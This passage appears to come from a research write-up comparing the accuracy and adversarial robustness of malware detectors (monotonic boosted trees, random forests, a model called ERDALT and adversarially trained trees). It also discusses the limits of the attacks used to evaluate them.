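| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen | 94.6% | 98.5% |

The guarantee makes the monotonic trees much worse at detecting malware, with an AUC of 76.2% compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees on the same 40 features. One reason is that a higher feature value can never lower their malware score. ERDALT was more robust than an ordinary neural network and better at telling malware from harmless files, but adversarially trained trees were about as robust as ERDALT and better at telling the two apart.

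Only the monotonic detectors with the 40 chosen features have a guarantee that would hold against an adaptive attacker, provided the attacker cannot lower those features. The other results come from black-box attacks that ran for at most 60 seconds each. The attacks for training and testing apparently came from the same software package, and the researchers did not design any against ERDALT itself. An attacker who knew how ERDALT combines features could look for an edit that lowers one of the combinations.
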